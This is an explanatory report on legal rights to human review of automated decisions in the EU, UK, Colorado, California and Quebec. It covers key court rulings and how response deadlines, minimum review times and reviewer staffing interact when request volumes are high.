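# Legal rights to human review of automated decisions, and how deadlines and staffing rules hold up under high volume

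## What a right to human review is and which laws grant one

A right to human review lets a person ask for a human to reconsider an automated decision about them. An automated decision here is any decision about a person that a computer system produces, even if a human plays some part. Lenders, employers, insurers, benefit agencies and online platforms make many such decisions, and laws in the European Union, the United Kingdom, Canada and the United States give the people affected some version of the right. The laws differ on who may ask for review and after what kind of decision. They agree more closely that the reviewer should take a fresh look and be able to change the outcome.

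### From a refusal to an answer

Suppose a woman in Leeds applies online for a £6,000 loan. The lender's scoring system checks her credit file and refuses the application within seconds, without anyone at the lender seeing it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application among the decisions serious enough to carry the right to human review (*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, 2026; ADM stands for automated decision-making).

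A lender that refuses a loan through an automated decision should give the applicant reasons. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) uses a loan as its example and says the applicant may need to know what data the system processed, what period the data covered, what the system decided and which risk factors it identified. The lender must tell her at the same time how to challenge the decision. If she notices that the system counted a debt she cleared last year, she might reply with the closing statement and ask for a person to look. She would then be making representations, asking for human intervention and contesting the decision. These are legally separate, though the ICO accepts that people will often do all three in one message.

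A reviewer at the lender then reads the data the system used and the evidence she has sent, decides whether the refusal stands, and keeps a record of the review. The lender has to answer her by the response deadline, which is the longest time the law allows between request and answer. In the UK this is one month, with an extension for complex cases. The default outcome is whatever consequence the law attaches to her application itself if nobody answers in time.

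The lender in this story is the "organisation", meaning the body that uses the automated system and must provide the review. The GDPR's term is "controller" and Colorado's is "deployer". The take-up rate is the share of an organisation's customers with an adverse decision who ask for a review, and the override rate is the share of reviewed decisions that the reviewer changes. The ICO wants organisations to monitor the override rate, because reviewers who regularly change decisions may have found a fault in the system.

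### Involvement before, review after

Human involvement is a person's part in making a decision, before it takes effect. Human review comes afterwards, at the request of the person affected, and the statutory term for it is "human intervention". The ICO tells organisations not to confuse the two. The distinction matters because the GDPR and its UK version give a right to human review only for solely automated decisions, meaning those in which no human plays a meaningful part before they take effect.

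Two of the ICO's examples show which decisions count as solely automated. In the first, a manager looks through data from an automated clocking-in system and then decides to warn an employee about lateness. The manager's involvement is meaningful, so these provisions give the employee no right to a review. In the second, a bank's algorithm decides in real time whether to offer a customer a higher credit limit, and no human looks at the decision unless the customer complains. That decision is solely automated, even though the customer could complain later.

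In the preamble to the regulation, "human intervention" means involvement, while in the article itself it means review. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the law firm Shoosmiths, notes that recital 71 in the preamble explains "solely" as "without any human intervention".

Human involvement before a decision and human review after it must both be more than a formality. A reviewer who confirms the system's output without examining the case does not satisfy the right to review, and a token signature beforehand does not take the decision outside that right. Spot checks do not qualify as either. They leave unchecked decisions without human involvement, and they are not reviews because the person affected did not ask for them. A single hiring process can produce some decisions that meaningfully involve a human and others that do not. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a successful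 candidate whose scores and answers a hiring manager weighs up, and an unsuccessful one whom a manager rejects with a click because of a low automated score. The second candidate's rejection may well count as solely automated.

The ICO published draft guidance on these provisions on 31 March 2026 and closed the consultation on 29 May. A statutory code of practice, which courts will have to take into account, is due no earlier than 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*.

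Shoosmiths observe that the older UK rules gave organisations a reason to involve a person before a decision was made, since that kept them outside Article 22. The 2025 reform relaxes those rules, and on their reading human involvement will matter mainly after the decision. If so, some of the checking will move from a stage that the organisation schedules to one that starts whenever people complain.

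### From a French ban to Article 22

The right to human review grew out of a French ban on fully automated decisions. In the 1970s a news report revealed that the French government wanted to link all its data on citizens through a single identifier, in a database called SAFARI. The scandal led to a general law on computing and civil liberties. *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions* (Djeffal, 2020) traces the law's rule on automated decisions to the government's 1976 draft, which forbade fully automated decisions by courts and public administrations. Parliament extended the ban to private bodies. Legislators had American "crime coefficients" in mind and feared a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer".

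The final text appears in the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977) and became law in January 1978. Article 2 barred courts from basing any judgment of human conduct on an automated profile, and barred public and private bodies from basing a decision solely on one. Article 3 gave everyone a right to know and contest the data and reasoning behind an automated result used against them. The law gave no right to a human reviewer, presumably because a human was already supposed to be making the decision. It did include an early default outcome for delays by the regulator. If the new data protection commission gave no opinion on a planned public-sector system within two months, renewable once, the law treated its silence as approval.

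Few countries copied the French rule until the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive required every member state to adopt a version of it. As Bygrave (2000) explains in *Minding the machine*, Article 15 of the directive gave people a right not to be subject to a decision with legal or significant effects if it was based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate them, for instance their creditworthiness or performance at work. There were exceptions for decisions that a law authorised, with safeguards, and for decisions about contracts. Under the contract exception, a lender could automate approvals freely, but to automate a refusal it needed "suitable measures" to protect the applicant. The only example in the text was an arrangement for the applicant to put a point of view.

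The European Commission had been more concrete in 1992, while the directive was still in draft. In a passage that Bygrave reproduces, it accepted that a lender could approve a loan on a positive score alone. After a negative score, the lender should protect the applicant, perhaps by delaying its final answer until it had made a "flesh and blood" study of the case. This was more generous than the later right because a person would study the case before the refusal became final, without the applicant having to ask. In the same document, the Commission worried that computer output looks so objective that a human decision-maker may give it too much weight. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output even when other evidence contradicts it, and it affects reviewers as much as anyone else.

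Bygrave compared Article 15 to a house of cards because it applied only if many conditions were all met, so an organisation could avoid it by showing that one was not. Authorities seldom enforced it, and the Future of Privacy Forum (2022) found that cases increased only under its successor, the GDPR. The largest penalty so far came in August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million for automated driver suspensions, a decision Uber has appealed (Mills & Reeve, *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making*, 2026).

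### Article 22, paragraph by paragraph

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), has applied since May 2018. Its Article 22 has four paragraphs.

Paragraph 1 gives the data subject, the person whom the data concern, a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing, including profiling" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Commentators long disagreed about whether this is a right that people must invoke or a ban that binds organisations from the start. Djeffal explains that if the rule applies only when somebody complains, an organisation may be tempted to break it and hope that few people complain. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted the rule as a ban in its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling.

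Paragraph 2 lifts the ban when the decision is necessary for a contract between the person and the organisation, when EU or national law authorises it, or when the person has given explicit consent.

Paragraph 3 contains the right to human review. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must put suitable safeguards in place, including "at least" the right to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Paragraph 3 does not cover decisions that a law authorises. Paragraph 2 requires that law to supply its own safeguards, so someone whose benefit claim is rejected by a statutory system must look for a right to a reviewer in the statute that authorises the system.

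Paragraph 4 allows decisions based on sensitive data, such as data about health or religion, only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest, and it again requires safeguards.

The four paragraphs don't set the number of reviewers, their workload or how long they should spend on a review. The response deadline comes from elsewhere in the regulation. Djeffal reads the open wording of "suitable measures" as a duty to build people's rights into the whole design of a decision system, including its human parts. On that reading, a lender that automates its refusals without hiring anyone to review them would arguably be in breach even before the first request arrived. This is one scholar's interpretation, and a regulator that used it to enforce staffing levels would have to set all the numbers itself.

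### The main laws

The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Other legislatures have addressed human review in laws on specific subjects, including platform work, content moderation and consumer protection.

| Law | Who holds the right | What triggers it | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 (EU) | Any data subject | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects, under the contract or consent exception | Applies since 25 May 2018 |
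| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Any data subject | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects, on any permitted ground | In force since 5 February 2026 |
| Platform Work Directive, Article 11 (EU) | People who work through a digital labour platform, employees or not | A decision that an automated system takes or supports | National laws due by 2 December 2026 |
| Digital Services Act, Article 20 (EU) | Users of an online platform, and people who report content to it | Removal or restriction of content, suspension of an account, a stop on payments, or a refusal to act on a report | Applies generally since 17 February 2024 |
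| Colorado SB 26-189 | Consumers | An adverse outcome in a consequential decision that automated technology materially influenced | From 1 January 2027 |
| California privacy regulations | Consumers, where the business offers a human appeal in place of an opt-out | A significant decision in which technology replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making | Automated-decision rules from 1 January 2027 |
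| Quebec's Law 25 | The person whom the decision concerns | A decision based exclusively on automated processing, with no threshold of significance | In force since 22 September 2023 |

The trigger column matters most for how many people can ask for a review. The GDPR, the UK articles and Quebec's law apply only to decisions made without a human, so an organisation can reduce the number of people entitled to a review by placing a real decision-maker in the process. That would not be enough in Colorado. The state's act covers technology that people use to "make, guide, or assist" a decision, in fields from lending and housing to health care and public benefits, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). If a loan officer relied heavily on a score, the applicant would still have a right to ask for "meaningful human review and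 reconsideration".

California provides for human review less directly. According to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), Californians have a right to opt out of automated decision-making, which Coloradans lack, but a business can avoid the opt-out by offering an appeal to a human reviewer. Whether a Californian gets a review therefore depends partly on which option the business chooses.

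The Platform Work Directive also covers decisions that an automated system only supported, so it is broader than Article 22 for the workers it covers. *EU Platform Work Directive* (Alvarado Caycho, 2026) lists human oversight and accountability in algorithmic management among the directive's general aims. Under the Digital Services Act, a user can complain about a moderation decision whether a machine or a moderator made it. The platform must decide the complaint under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means", which still allows a good deal of automation in the review.

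Other UK rules can also lead to human review. When a public authority processes someone's data on the basis of its public task, that person may object, and the authority must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds for continuing. Shoosmiths reasons that someone has to review at least the general practice to answer the objection. Police and other law enforcement bodies can skip the ordinary safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but they must then reconsider the decision themselves, with meaningful human involvement, as soon as reasonably practicable, even if nobody requests it.

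### Why the AI Act is different

Two articles of the EU AI Act, the Union's 2024 regulation on AI systems, look much like a right to review without granting one.

Article 14 requires companies that build high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them in use. According to the National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making*, the overseer must be able to understand and critically assess the output and, where appropriate, disregard, override or reverse it. Because this duty applies to the system as a whole, a rejected applicant cannot invoke it, and an overseer may be doing the job properly without ever opening that applicant's file.

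Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives individuals a right to an explanation. It applies when a deployer has used the output of a high-risk system to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can demand a clear explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision, but the deployer does not have to reconsider it. If a bank used such a system to score a loan applicant, someone at the bank would have to be able to overrule the system under Article 14, and she could ask for an explanation under Article 86. She would still need Article 22 of the GDPR to have her file reopened.

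The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the EU AI Act's Chapter III, which include Article 14. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), those sections will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for uses such as recruitment and creditworthiness assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

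Article 86 is in a later chapter, outside the postponed part of the act, so it seems to apply from 2 August 2026. Mondaq's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* confirms that this is the act's general application date. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the article that classifies systems as high-risk is in the postponed part. Anyone who relies on Article 86 before December 2027 should expect a dispute over whether it covers any systems yet.

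### Two meanings of "response-time minimum"

A rule that sets a "response-time minimum" could set a minimum standard of promptness, which is a deadline for answering every request and therefore a maximum response time. Or it could set a minimum review time, the least time that a reviewer must be given, or must spend, on one case. Both matter to the woman in Leeds, who wants an answer this month and wants somebody to read the closing statement she attached.

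UK ministers may already have the power to set a deadline for human review or a required number of minutes per case. Article 22D lets them regulate "how and when" organisations must carry out the safeguards. "When" plainly covers a deadline. It is less certain that "how" covers minutes per case, but the wording does not obviously exclude it.

Deadlines and minimum review times both draw on the same staff hours. Suppose the lender has five reviewers who each spend 30 hours a week on reviews, 150 hours in all, and a proper review takes half an hour. Its review capacity, the number of reviews its staff can complete in a period at a given time per case, is 300 a week. Then 600 requests a week start to arrive. If the law sets only a deadline, the lender can meet it by cutting each review to 15 minutes. If the law sets only a half-hour minimum per review, reviews keep their length and the backlog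 grows by 300 cases a week. After four weeks, 1,200 people are waiting, which is four weeks' work, and soon every new request will miss a one-month deadline.

A caseload cap, the largest number of cases one reviewer may handle in a set period, is subject to the same limit. A cap of sixty cases a week for each of these reviewers would give each case half an hour on average, but would leave the same 300 people without an answer. To meet the deadline and keep the half hour, the lender has to find another 150 reviewer hours a week or receive fewer requests. Some of those requests may be avoidable, as the ICO points out that people who get an incomplete or unclear explanation may feel they have to use their rights when they otherwise would not.

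## Deciding which decisions carry the right

The number of reviews an organisation owes depends first on how many of its decisions carry the right. Under the GDPR and its UK version, a decision carries the right only if it is about a person, affects that person significantly, and took effect without a human playing a meaningful part. An adviser would then check whether one of the law's exceptions or exemptions applies. Colorado and California use different tests for the human's part.

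### Is there a decision, and who made it?

The UK GDPR does not define "decision". The ICO takes it to mean a conclusion reached after some evaluation of personal information. A payment system that rejects a type of card the business has chosen not to accept makes no decision in this sense, because it only applies a rule the business set in advance. A lettings platform does make a decision when it weighs someone's letting history, landlord ratings and payment behaviour and blocks a lease.

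A lender that refuses anyone with a credit score below 580 probably could not use the payment card example to argue that it is only following a rule. A human set the cutoff in advance, as in that example, but the score is itself an evaluation of the applicant.

Who made the decision is less clear when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. A lender turned down an applicant, known in the case as OQ, after receiving a poor score. OQ asked SCHUFA for the data behind it. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms but kept the weighting of the factors secret, and it argued that the lender had made the decision. After the data protection authority in Hesse rejected OQ's complaint, OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden,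 which referred the question to the EU's Court of Justice.

In December 2023, in case C-634/21, the Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract with the person. According to the Wiesbaden court, a poor score led to a refused loan in almost every case. The Court of Justice was worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's step counted, the agency would have no duties to the applicant under Article 22, and the lender would usually be unable to explain a score it had not calculated.

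The ruling makes it harder to avoid the right by splitting a decision between two companies. However, SCHUFA's reviewer can correct a score but cannot grant a loan, so an applicant who wins there still has to go back to the lender. The agency's duties also depend on how its customers use the score. The same score may be a decision at a bank that uses it as a cut-off and only preparation at one that weighs it against payslips and an interview, and the agency may not know which bank does what. An agency with tens of millions of people on file would be wise to plan for reviews as if most of its customers used the score as a cut-off.

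British courts do not have to follow the ruling, which came after the UK left the EU. The UK rules address part of the same problem differently, by requiring an organisation that claims meaningful human involvement to consider how far its decision relies on profiling. They require this because, as the ICO points out, profiling is often too complex for a human reviewer to explain or challenge fully.

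### How much must the decision matter?

A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's legal rights or status. The ICO's examples include granting or refusing a visa, a benefit or a licence, setting a tax bill and issuing a fine. "Similarly significant" effects are harder to identify. Freezing a bank account can qualify because it affects the person's finances, and so can using an algorithm to set workers' pay for each factory shift. A film recommendation is unlikely to qualify. An online game that profiles children to keep them playing probably qualifies, even though nobody has refused them anything.

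The same decision can be trivial for one person and serious for another. The ICO advises organisations that cannot confidently separate the two groups to apply the safeguards to everyone. This is sensible, but it increases the possible number of requests. If a company makes a million small decisions and a few thousand affect vulnerable people, it may have to offer a review of all of them.

Colorado and California avoid some of this uncertainty by listing the fields covered. California's list of significant decisions covers financial and lending services, housing, education, employment and health care. A business can tell from the list roughly how many of its decisions are covered, which it can't do with the phrase "similarly significant". But a serious decision in an unlisted field carries no right to review.

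### The nominal human

Most disputes are about the third question, whether a person was involved in the decision. According to the ICO, designing the system or only entering the data does not count as involvement. The person must step in while the outcome can still change, and must have the authority and training to change it.

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that Uber's deactivation of the accounts of drivers in the UK and Portugal on suspicion of fraud counted as solely automated. Uber said that staff at its Kraków office had investigated and decided the cases, and the district court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal court found that the human involvement was not much more than a symbolic act, because nobody had heard the drivers first and Uber had not shown what its staff knew or how they reached their conclusions.

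On the same day, the court ruled against Ola, another ride-hailing company, and ordered it to disclose how it used fraud probability scores and earnings profiles in automated decisions about its drivers.

The Uber ruling in effect made the company prove that its staff had taken part in the decisions. That seems right, since a driver in London cannot know what Uber's reviewers in Kraków do. But the drivers needed more than two years of litigation to establish that Article 22 covered them, and few people who lose an account or a loan will litigate for that long.

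Lenders have a strong incentive to avoid reviews by adding a token human check. Suppose a lender refuses 20,000 applications a month and 5% of those applicants ask for a review. At half an hour each, the 1,000 reviews take 500 hours. If the lender instead had clerks confirm every refusal before it went out, at ten seconds each, the work would take about 56 hours, roughly a ninth as long, and on paper nobody would have a right to a review any more. Genuine human involvement, at ten minutes per refusal, would take about 3,300 hours, more than six times as long as the reviews.

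Courts and regulators can treat a decision as automated despite a clerk's ten-second check, as the Amsterdam judges in effect did. But someone first has to discover how brief the check was. A lender that considers its decisions human will not tell applicants about a right to human review, so the applicants with the best reason to challenge the process are unlikely to learn that they can.

### What Colorado and California ask instead

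Colorado's "materially influenced" test makes it hard to avoid the right to human review by adding a clerk to an automated decision. The Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, meant to take effect on 1 January 2027, include several examples in which people take part in the decision and the applicant still has rights. In one, an employer gives an automated score the same weight as its interviewers' scores. In another, an employee looks over the score and the data behind it before a landlord sets a security deposit. In a third, two human reviewers check a system's recommendation not to promote a software developer.

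The word "materially" could set at least two standards. A broad standard would cover any decision in which the output was a factor of some weight, while a narrow one would cover only those that would have been different without it. Suppose an employer gave an automated score half the weight, but a candidate did so badly at interview that no score could have saved the application. The candidate would have a right to review under the broad standard but not under the narrow one. The narrow standard would mean fewer reviews, but to determine who had the right, the employer would have to work out what it would have decided without the score. It might find it cheaper to offer everyone a review. The broad standard is easier to apply, though it would cover many decisions in which a person had already taken real care.

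California's approach is closer to the European one. Its regulations do not apply to a business if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. A manager who reads the file passes this test even if they then follow the score, but a clerk who clicks through refusals does not.

A covered California business must let people opt out of the automated process unless it offers an appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the result. People opt out before they know the outcome, so the business has to decide their cases another way, including cases the system would have approved. Appeals come only from people who have received a decision they dislike. A business with many approvals and few refusals will usually find it cheaper to offer appeals, which also lets it keep using the automated system for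 everyone.

A California employer that uses automated decision-making technology solely to assess whether applicants can do the job may deny them both an opt-out and an appeal, provided that the system works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. A similar exception covers allocating work and setting pay. A job applicant rejected by software in Los Angeles may therefore have a weaker claim to a human reviewer than one in Denver.

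The table applies the tests to a rejected rental application. It assumes that the GDPR's contract exception covers the landlord's system.

| How the landlord rejects the application | GDPR and UK GDPR | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system rejects it and nobody looks | Right to review | Right to review, as far as commercially reasonable | Opt-out, or a human appeal in its place |
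| A clerk confirms the rejection without reading the file | Right to review, though the landlord may dispute it | Right to review, as far as commercially reasonable | Opt-out or appeal, though the landlord may dispute it |
| A manager reads the file, gives the score heavy weight and rejects | None against the landlord; in the EU, the company that calculated the score may owe one under *SCHUFA* | Right to review, as far as commercially reasonable | None |

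### "To the extent commercially reasonable"

Colorado gives the right to more people than Europe does, but a consumer gets a meaningful human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The draft rules list seven factors for judging this: the type of review required, how much harm the outcome does, whether the outcome can be reversed, what examining the primary evidence would add, the deployer's size and capacity, the marginal cost and technical feasibility of the review, and the availability of qualified reviewers. No single factor is decisive. The deployer must show, with specific evidence, that a review would not be commercially reasonable.

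The draft creates a presumption that a review is reasonable if the outcome is a "severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need". A deployer can rebut the presumption by showing that the review is technically or financially impossible or could not change the outcome. In the draft's main example, a property company uses a system to decide which low-income tenants may renew their leases. The system counts several rule violations against one tenant but does not account for an investigation that cleared the tenant of fault. The company must read the tenant's evidence unless it can rebut the presumption.

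There are good arguments for limiting which decisions carry the right. The "materially influenced" test is so wide that a landlord with a dozen flats who consulted a screening score may owe a review, and may have nobody to do it except the person who made the decision. Some reviews would also be pointless. The draft mentions a grant programme that automatically rejects home buyers with incomes above $75,000. If the income figure is correct and the applicant does not dispute it, a reviewer can do little, and the time would be better spent on another case.

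Capacity and the availability of reviewers depend partly on the deployer's own choices. A lender that can review only half the requests it receives could argue that it has no qualified reviewers available for the rest, and its backlog would be easy to document. Placing the burden of proof on the lender gives little protection here, because the shortage is real even though the lender caused it. The lender's opponents could argue under the marginal cost factor that one more review takes half an hour of somebody's time, which is reasonable when a large loan is at stake. Since the factors have no fixed weights, either side could win. The rule would be safer if a shortage of reviewers counted only when the deployer had staffed for the number of requests it should have expected.

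The presumption for basic needs does not fully solve this. The draft treats a non-renewed lease as the denial of a basic need, without discussing whether it is irreversible, but the presumption probably would not cover most refused loans and job applications. Letting a deployer rebut the presumption by showing that a review could not change the outcome is also somewhat circular, because someone would have to look at the case to know that, unless the refusal rests on a fixed and undisputed fact.

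Even when the deployer provides a review, it can be cursory. For example, a shopper applies for a store credit card at the till, and the system refuses. The reviewer confirms the refusal after checking that the system worked properly and that the shopper's credit score was below the threshold. Under the draft, the reviewer need not examine the underlying evidence. This is quick and probably adequate for a store card, but a lender that reviewed mortgage refusals the same way would check its software without examining the evidence about each applicant.

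### When the law permits the automation

In the EU, a significant, solely automated decision is unlawful unless one of Article 22's three exceptions applies. If none applies, the person affected can complain that the decision was unlawful, which is a stronger claim than a request for review.

The contract exception covers only automation that is "necessary". In guidelines adopted in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities say that automation is not necessary if an effective and less intrusive method would achieve the same goal. They accept that high volume can make it necessary, and give the example of an employer that receives tens of thousands of applications for a job and cannot practically find suitable candidates without an automated first sift. High volume can therefore justify automation while also making it harder to provide the reviews that the exception requires.

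A law that authorises automated decisions must also supply the safeguards, and Finland offers a clear model for public administration. Since 1 May 2023, its Administrative Procedure Act has allowed an authority to decide a case automatically only if the case needs no individual judgment or an official has already made the necessary judgments. The system must follow rules that people wrote in advance on the basis of the law, which excludes a model that derives its own criteria from past cases. Unless the decision gives applicants what they asked for, the person affected must also be able to ask the authority to reconsider it free of charge, and a human handles that request.

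The Finnish rule lets an agency automate decisions only if human reconsideration is available, so the agency has to plan for reviews before it introduces a system. The rule also leaves the harder cases to officials, which should make the remaining reviews simpler. However, it rules out many of the systems that agencies might want. It also doesn't guarantee fast reviews, because an agency can meet the condition and still have too few officials to answer the requests.

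The UK has moved in the other direction, from a ban with exceptions to a general permission with safeguards. The ICO lists two remaining restrictions. First, an organisation may base a solely automated decision on sensitive data only with explicit consent, or if a condition of substantial public interest applies and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. Second, it may not use "recognised legitimate interests" as its lawful basis for a solely automated decision. These are purposes that Parliament has approved in advance, such as detecting crime, and an organisation does not have to weigh them against the effect on people. It may still rely on ordinary legitimate interests, which do require that weighing.

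The reform should increase the number of decisions that carry the right to review. A company that could not automate a decision before, because it had no contract, law or consent to rely on, may now be able to do so if it offers the safeguards. Supporters can argue that this is more useful than a ban that authorities seldom enforced. Critics can object that it puts more of the work on the people affected. A ban makes an automated refusal without a valid exception unlawful whether or not anyone complains, but under the new rules a mistaken refusal may stand until the applicant notices the mistake and asks for a person to review it. How well the system works then depends on the organisation's capacity to answer these requests.

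### The Digital Omnibus and Article 22

The EU is considering a smaller step in the same direction. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws, including the GDPR. (It is separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI, which is already in force.) Article 22 currently opens by giving people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. The proposal would have replaced that opening with a statement of when organisations may make such decisions. It would also have let an organisation use the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision, which would relax the necessity test in the 2018 guidelines. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions.

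By June 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, had apparently gone back to the old structure of Article 22 while still making the contract exception easier to use. Reports that it had dropped the change go back to its first compromise draft of February 2026. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed that draft's apparent removal of the changes to the article's structure. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a compromise text of 21 May, amends Article 22 again. It appears to restore the "right not to be subject" and keeps the right to human intervention, but its recital 38 still includes the Commission's point that an organisation may automate a contract decision even if a human could also take it. A table in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a note of 11 June on the next draft, records no changes to either the recital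 or the amended article.

The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* describes the position's main changes to the GDPR but does not mention Article 22, so it is unclear whether the June wording survived. Negotiations can start only once the European Parliament adopts its own position. It had not done so by late October, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, which relays an account by the privacy group noyb. Most members of the centre-right European People's Party have tended to favour looser digital rules, centre-left members have so far wanted to keep the existing ones, and far-right groups have increasingly opposed the proposals. Ireland, which holds the Council presidency until the end of December, had hoped for an agreement with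 Parliament by then, according to CENTR's *EU policy update June 2026* (2026). That now looks very hard to achieve. Until the two institutions agree, the present Article 22 applies unchanged.

The package has critics on both sides. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, complains that the Council is cutting the reform's binding text, adding to the recitals and leaving more to regulators whose strict readings made a reform necessary. Recital 38 could lead to that kind of dispute, because a recital helps courts interpret an article but is not binding on its own. Ponce Del Castillo (2026), in *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe’s Digital Safeguards*, is concerned about workers. The package would not repeal the Platform Work Directive's separate right to human review, but drivers and couriers also use the GDPR to obtain information and evidence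 about automated decisions. Weaker GDPR safeguards could leave them with less to show a reviewer.

Making the contract exception easier to meet would probably lead to more reviews. A bank that now has a loan officer involved in each decision because it doubts that automation is "necessary" could remove the officer, and every applicant it then refused would gain a right to human intervention. The bank would save the officer's time on each application but would need reviewers for challenged refusals.

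## Telling people about the right and forecasting how many will use it

When an organisation must offer a review to everyone it refuses, only some of them will request one. The number depends partly on whether the notice gives reasons they can dispute, and partly on how easy it is to send a request.

### What the notice must explain

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as a poor risk. The customer, called CK in court papers, wanted to know why. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. It also disclosed a score that showed very good credit, which made the refusal harder to understand. In October 2019, a federal court ruled that CK was entitled to more information. Dun & Bradstreet provided none, and the City of Vienna, which was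 responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had already done enough.

CK sued again, and the Vienna court referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), the Court of Justice held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the organisation actually applied to their data. It based this right on the GDPR's rules on access to personal data and linked it to Article 22, because people can't usefully contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it.

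The Vienna court's expert had wanted the agency to disclose its formula, CK's value for each factor, and a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers. The Court of Justice held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, since neither is concise and intelligible. It suggested that the agency might satisfy the rule by telling CK how much the result would have changed with different data.

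An explanation of that kind suits a refusal notice. If the lender in Leeds wrote that its system would have approved the loan but for an outstanding debt of £2,900, the applicant would know at once to send her closing statement. She might never connect the refusal with the old debt if the lender told her only that her credit score was too low.

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. A company that makes this argument must now show the information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the competing interests case by case. The Court rejected an Austrian rule under which trade secrets generally defeated the right of access. This protects people from having their requests refused without outside review, but the process can be slow. CK obtained the ruling more than five years after an Austrian court first decided in her favour.

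People have to ask for this explanation under the GDPR, but in the UK the organisation must provide it without being asked. The ICO wants the notice to address the particular decision, not just repeat the privacy policy. It should cover the factors that contributed, whether profiling was involved and whether another company's data affected the result. To write such a notice, the organisation needs a system that records the main steps behind each decision.

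Colorado's draft rules go into the most detail. The Colorado Department of Law would give deployers thirty days after an adverse decision to send a written disclosure, through two channels if they have two, such as email and post. The disclosure must give specific main reasons. A deployer cannot just cite its internal policies, but "credit score and length of employment" would be enough. If a score contributed to the decision, the deployer must disclose the score and the data behind it. If a single fact led to automatic refusal, such as a credit score of 580, the deployer must name that fact. It may withhold trade secrets if it tells the consumer it is doing so. But a deployer that cannot explain how its system influenced the decision would be in breach, however complex the model.

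A notice that satisfies Colorado law may still be less useful than the one the Court of Justice had in mind. A rejected borrower who reads "credit score and length of employment" learns what counted against them, but not whether another six months in the job would have changed the decision.

### Making the request

The notice should take people straight to a way to request human review. Colorado's draft requires at least two methods, one of them online if the deployer has a website or app. People must be able to send a request at any hour, in few steps and without opening a new account. These measures should lead more people to use the right. An online form also saves the organisation work, which can tempt it to close the other channels. The Fair Work Commission, Australia's national workplace tribunal, already receives about 73% of dismissal applications through its online portal. It wants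 to raise that to nearly 99% and is withdrawing the paper forms, except for people who need them for accessibility reasons. An organisation that did this without exceptions would lose requests from people who struggle with websites, including some with good cases.

Proof of identity is harder to get right. A review can expose someone's financial or medical file, so the organisation has to know who is asking, but any check will also stop some genuine applicants. Under the Colorado draft, deployers must use the data they already hold where possible and may not charge for the check. They may ask for a notarised affidavit only if they pay for the notary. If the check fails, the deployer need not carry out the review, but it must explain how to fix the problem. A personal link in the refusal email would probably be enough proof of identity in most low-risk cases.

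The form must also have room for new evidence. In Colorado, people must be able to explain why they want a review, identify the information they contest and add documents. More people will request a review if documents are optional than if they are required at the start, though reviewers will then receive more requests with no new evidence.

The draft could create unnecessary reviews when a system rejects someone because information is missing. The notice must list what is missing, but the deployer need not accept the missing information until the person asks for human review. A job applicant who left out a professional licence would have to request a full review just to send a copy. An employer that accepted the licence anyway and ran the application again would save a reviewer's time. The draft does let people who correct wrong data have the decision made again, which should also keep some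 cases from reaching human reviewers.

Under the draft, deployers should also suspend the adverse outcome during a review where they can. That protects people from harm while they wait, but it gives a tenant about to lose a lease a reason to request a review even if the case is weak.

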